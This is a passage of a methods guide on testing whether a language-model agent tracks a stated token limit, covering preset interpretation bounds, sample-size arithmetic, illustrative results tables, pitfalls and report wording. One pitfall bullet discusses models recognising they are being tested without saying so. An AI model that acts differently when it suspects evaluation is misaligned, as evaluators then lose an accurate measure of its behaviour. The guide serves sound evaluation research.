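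The experimenter also decides in advance how to interpret the slope. It counts as flat if its whole 95% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and as showing that the agent responds to the limit if the whole interval lies above 0.2. Any other result is inconclusive.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also fixes such bounds in advance and adds two checks that suit this test. In the first, the experimenter runs one condition twice on the same model, and any difference between the two sets of results is noise. The second is a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist. Here, the harness sends the agent an explicit instruction to save its work and stop at 54,000 tokens. If the agent can't leave usable code even then, a low share of usable results is weak evidence about whether it tracks its limit.

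### How many runs the test needs

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula. For a yes-or-no outcome with one run per job and different jobs in each condition, the number of runs per condition is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The first factor is about 7.849.

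The negotiation study found deal rates of 4% without a countdown and 32% with one. To tell those apart, an experimenter needs

7.849 × (0.0384 + 0.2176) / 0.28² = 25.6, or 26 runs per condition.

To tell 32% from 42%, the sum is

7.849 × (0.2176 + 0.2436) / 0.10² = 362 runs per condition.

The formula is rough when successes are rare, since 4% of 26 runs is only about one run. A standard correction raises the 26 runs to 33. The negotiation study had 300 runs per condition, far more than it needed for its main result but slightly too few to detect a ten-point difference reliably.

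With 120 jobs per condition, the coding test could detect a rise in usable results from 32% to 50%, but it would often miss a smaller one. Using the same jobs in every condition makes a rise easier to detect, because differences in difficulty between jobs partly cancel out.

### Results that support a verdict

Suppose the runs under the long real limit give these results, with tokens in thousands. Typical use is the geometric mean, and the last column shows the right answer in brackets:

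| Stated limit | Counter | Typical use | Usable at cutoff | Task score | Reported left after 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 112 | 45% | 32% | – |
| 60 | None | 83 | 38% | 14% | 37 (20) |
| 120 | None | 86 | 88% | 47% | 97 (80) |
| 60 | Right | 52 | 91% | 30% | 20 (20) |
| 120 | Right | 103 | 90% | 58% | 80 (80) |
| 120 | 1.5 times too high | 70 | 92% | 40% | 60 (80) |

The check for leaks finds nothing, and the repeated condition gives nearly the same figures both times.

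With a correct counter, the slope is 0.99 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.08), so the agent responds to the stated limit. It stops at 52,000 under one limit and 103,000 under the other, which general haste would not explain. With the wrong counter, it stops at 70,000, close to the 72,000 predicted for a cue reactor, so it evidently compares the displayed figure with the stated limit.

Without a counter, the slope is 0.05 (interval −0.04 to 0.14), which counts as flat. Stating a limit reduces use by about a quarter, but the size of the limit makes almost no difference. The agent seems to react to the mention of a limit and ignore the number.

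When asked, the agent has a rough idea of how many tokens it has used. Without a counter, its estimates of the tokens remaining are 17,000 too high under both limits, so it must have read the limit correctly and estimated its use at 23,000 tokens when it had used 40,000. But it doesn't stop at about 94,000 tokens under the short limit or run into the cutoff under the long one, as it would if it acted on a count with the same proportional error.

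The agent plans around a limit when a counter shows how much it has used, but there is no sign that it acts on a count of its own. If an operator removed the counter, the agent would often leave broken code at the 60,000-token cutoff.

### Results that don't

Suppose that a second model, in the same harness, typically uses 49,000 and 57,000 tokens under the two stated limits without a counter, and 47,000 and 61,000 with a correct one. The slopes are 0.22 (−0.03 to 0.47) without the counter and 0.38 (0.13 to 0.63) with it. Although both are positive, the interval without the counter includes zero, so that slope doesn't establish that the model has even a weak awareness of its limit.

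Both slopes are inconclusive by the rule fixed in advance, though, probably because the model gets stuck after about 55,000 tokens and gives up before the longer limit matters. Task scores are between 3% and 6% in every condition, and only about one run in ten leaves usable code, even when the harness prompts the agent to save its work and stop. An agent that tracks its limit but has run out of ideas could produce these figures, and so could one that stops out of habit and whose runs vary a lot.

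More runs of the same jobs would narrow the intervals but would not distinguish between these explanations. To do that, the experimenter needs easier functions and lower limits, such as 20,000 and 40,000 tokens.

### Failures to check for

Six problems can produce a convincing but wrong verdict:

- **The tasks are too hard.** Scores then stay near zero in every condition, including the positive control. Tasks that are too easy hide differences as well. In a version of the negotiations without the speaking delay, *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* found that a countdown raised the deal rate from 0% to 3% with 15 seconds allowed and from 1% to 84% with 30 seconds. With two minutes or more, nearly every negotiation ended in a deal either way. A pilot study should find the range where a cue can make a difference. It also helps to sort failed runs,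 as Igbinedion and colleagues did, into those where the agent gave up citing a lack of tokens and those where it tried and failed.
- **A clock or log leaks the answer.** The agent may find its token use in a log file, or the limit in the harness's settings. A leaked limit shows up as a difference between the two real limits before the shorter one is reached. Leaked use shows up as accurate reports that get worse once the experimenter removes the file.
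- **The questions interfere.** If the experimenter questions the agent itself instead of a copy, runs with questions may end at different points from runs without them. Instructions can interfere too. Devoto and colleagues told models to consider compacting only once they had used 85% of their context budget. With that instruction, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at about 84% of a 128,000-token budget. Without it, Kimi did so at 29%.
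- **The model suspects a test.** It may say so in its reasoning, most likely when the wrong counter passes the stated limit and the run continues. But silence proves little. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't show whether it recognised the test while it was working. Comparing the runs with logs of ordinary work may reveal a difference.
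- **Repeated runs count as independent.** Suppose each condition has only 12 jobs of its own and runs each one ten times. If outcomes on the same job have a correlation of 0.5, the 120 runs are worth about 22 independent ones, too few even to tell 4% from 32%. The problem shows when the confidence interval widens after the experimenter resamples whole jobs instead of single runs. On one reading test, Miller found that the standard error tripled once it allowed for related questions. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can make this correction.
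- **The provider changes the model.** The same condition then gives different results in different batches. Even the route to a model can matter. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) sent identical prompts to the same open model through two services and got different verdicts in 22% of cases. The experimenter should run the conditions in random order, not one after another, and record details such as the provider, context limit and retries, as *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends.

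### Wording the report

"The agent is budget-aware" would blur the five claims that such a test has to keep apart. For the first model, the results support this wording:

| Claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Behaviour varies with the limit | "With a correct counter, the agent used about twice as many tokens under a stated limit of 120,000 as under 60,000. Without a counter, it used about the same amount under both." |
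| Behaviour varies with a cue | "A counter that overstated use by half made the agent stop at about 70,000 tokens instead of 103,000." |
| The agent reports the limit correctly | "With a correct counter, the agent reported its remaining tokens correctly. Without one, its answers were about 17,000 too high." |
| A hidden state carries the quantity | "The study did not examine hidden states." |
| The model updates that state and uses it | "The study did not test this. The agent's behaviour gave no sign that it acts on a count of its own." |

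The report should also name the model version, harness, dates and kind of task. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on similar questions in general. The confidence intervals here treat the 120 jobs as a sample of porting jobs, so they apply to similar porting jobs but not to literature searches or week-long projects.

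For the second model, the report should say that the agent did not solve enough of the task under any condition for this test to show whether it responds to a stated limit.
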